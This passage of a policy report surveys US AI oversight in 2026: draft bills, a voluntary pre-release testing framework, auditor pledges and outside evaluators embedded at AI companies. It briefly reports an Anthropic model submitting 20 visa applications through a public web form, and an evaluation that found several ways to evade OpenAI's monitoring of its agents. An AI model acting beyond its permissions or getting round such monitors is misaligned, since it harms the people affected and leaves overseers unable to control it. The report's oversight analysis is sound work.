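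FRONTIER has changed the most since its first draft. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan introduced the first version on July 23 with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised bill. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported the earlier version because technology changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. In a press release on Capitol Releases, he argues for competing verifiers who answer for "real-world outcomes".

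Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but it could also reward those who ask the fewest questions, particularly if developers choose and pay them. SAFE would avoid this by using government staff, who would test models before a company used them, even internally. They could therefore see models that a rule triggered by public release would miss. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) published the sponsors' outline on November 19, and the bill is still a discussion draft.

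Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. At METR's recent rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The FTC could use a 6(b) inquiry to collect evidence for the new regulator during that period. Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills as mainly about future models, so an inquiry into past training runs and incidents would overlap little with the bills.

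### The voluntary framework of June 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government's actions made cooperation look less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice.

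Officials may have learned a great deal from these models, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Lawmakers therefore have no public record of which models the government tested, what it found or whether a company refused a request. A secret process can stop a dangerous release, but it does little to help Congress write a rule.

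In October, the administration took a harder line on incidents. After Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, the task force responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". But Curi and colleagues point out that it named no penalty for companies that did not report incidents.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. The President's science advisers will also write a report on AI risk. The period ends on February 12, 2027, so the task force could have its first results before a new Congress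 has organized an inquiry. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have since agreed to dates for carrying out a September accord with Trump. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very limited audit.

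### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Access like this can reveal things that a written order would miss, because the order covers only the problems the FTC thought of when it drafted its questions. Someone inside the company can notice a strange log and investigate it right away. In one review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways to avoid the monitoring and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.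 METR published the findings in October 2026, and OpenAI said it now monitors every such run of its most capable models. The FTC's chatbot study has not produced any comparable public findings.

The companies still control part of what the public reads. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so "narrow" needs a definition that someone other than Anthropic can enforce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The FTC must also withhold confidential business information, but a statute sets that limit, and the company cannot apply it by itself.

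A bigger problem is that evaluators who work by invitation have limited scope. They see only the companies that let them in, and they cannot put an executive under oath or demand a cloud supplier's bills to check a developer's account of its training runs. In a letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

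Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also omits their legal powers. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and see its books, and obstructing them is a crime, while METR needs Anthropic's consent for access. METR may be freer to publish what it finds, though, because bank examiners' reports are normally secret.

Congress could give outside evaluators a similar right of access while leaving them free to publish. Without such a right, if a developer ended an evaluator's access during a dispute over missing logs, the evaluator could tell the public that it had lost access but could not make the company produce the logs. The FTC could order the company to explain under oath what the evaluator had asked for and why the company had refused, and could subpoena the logs if the company had not already deleted them.
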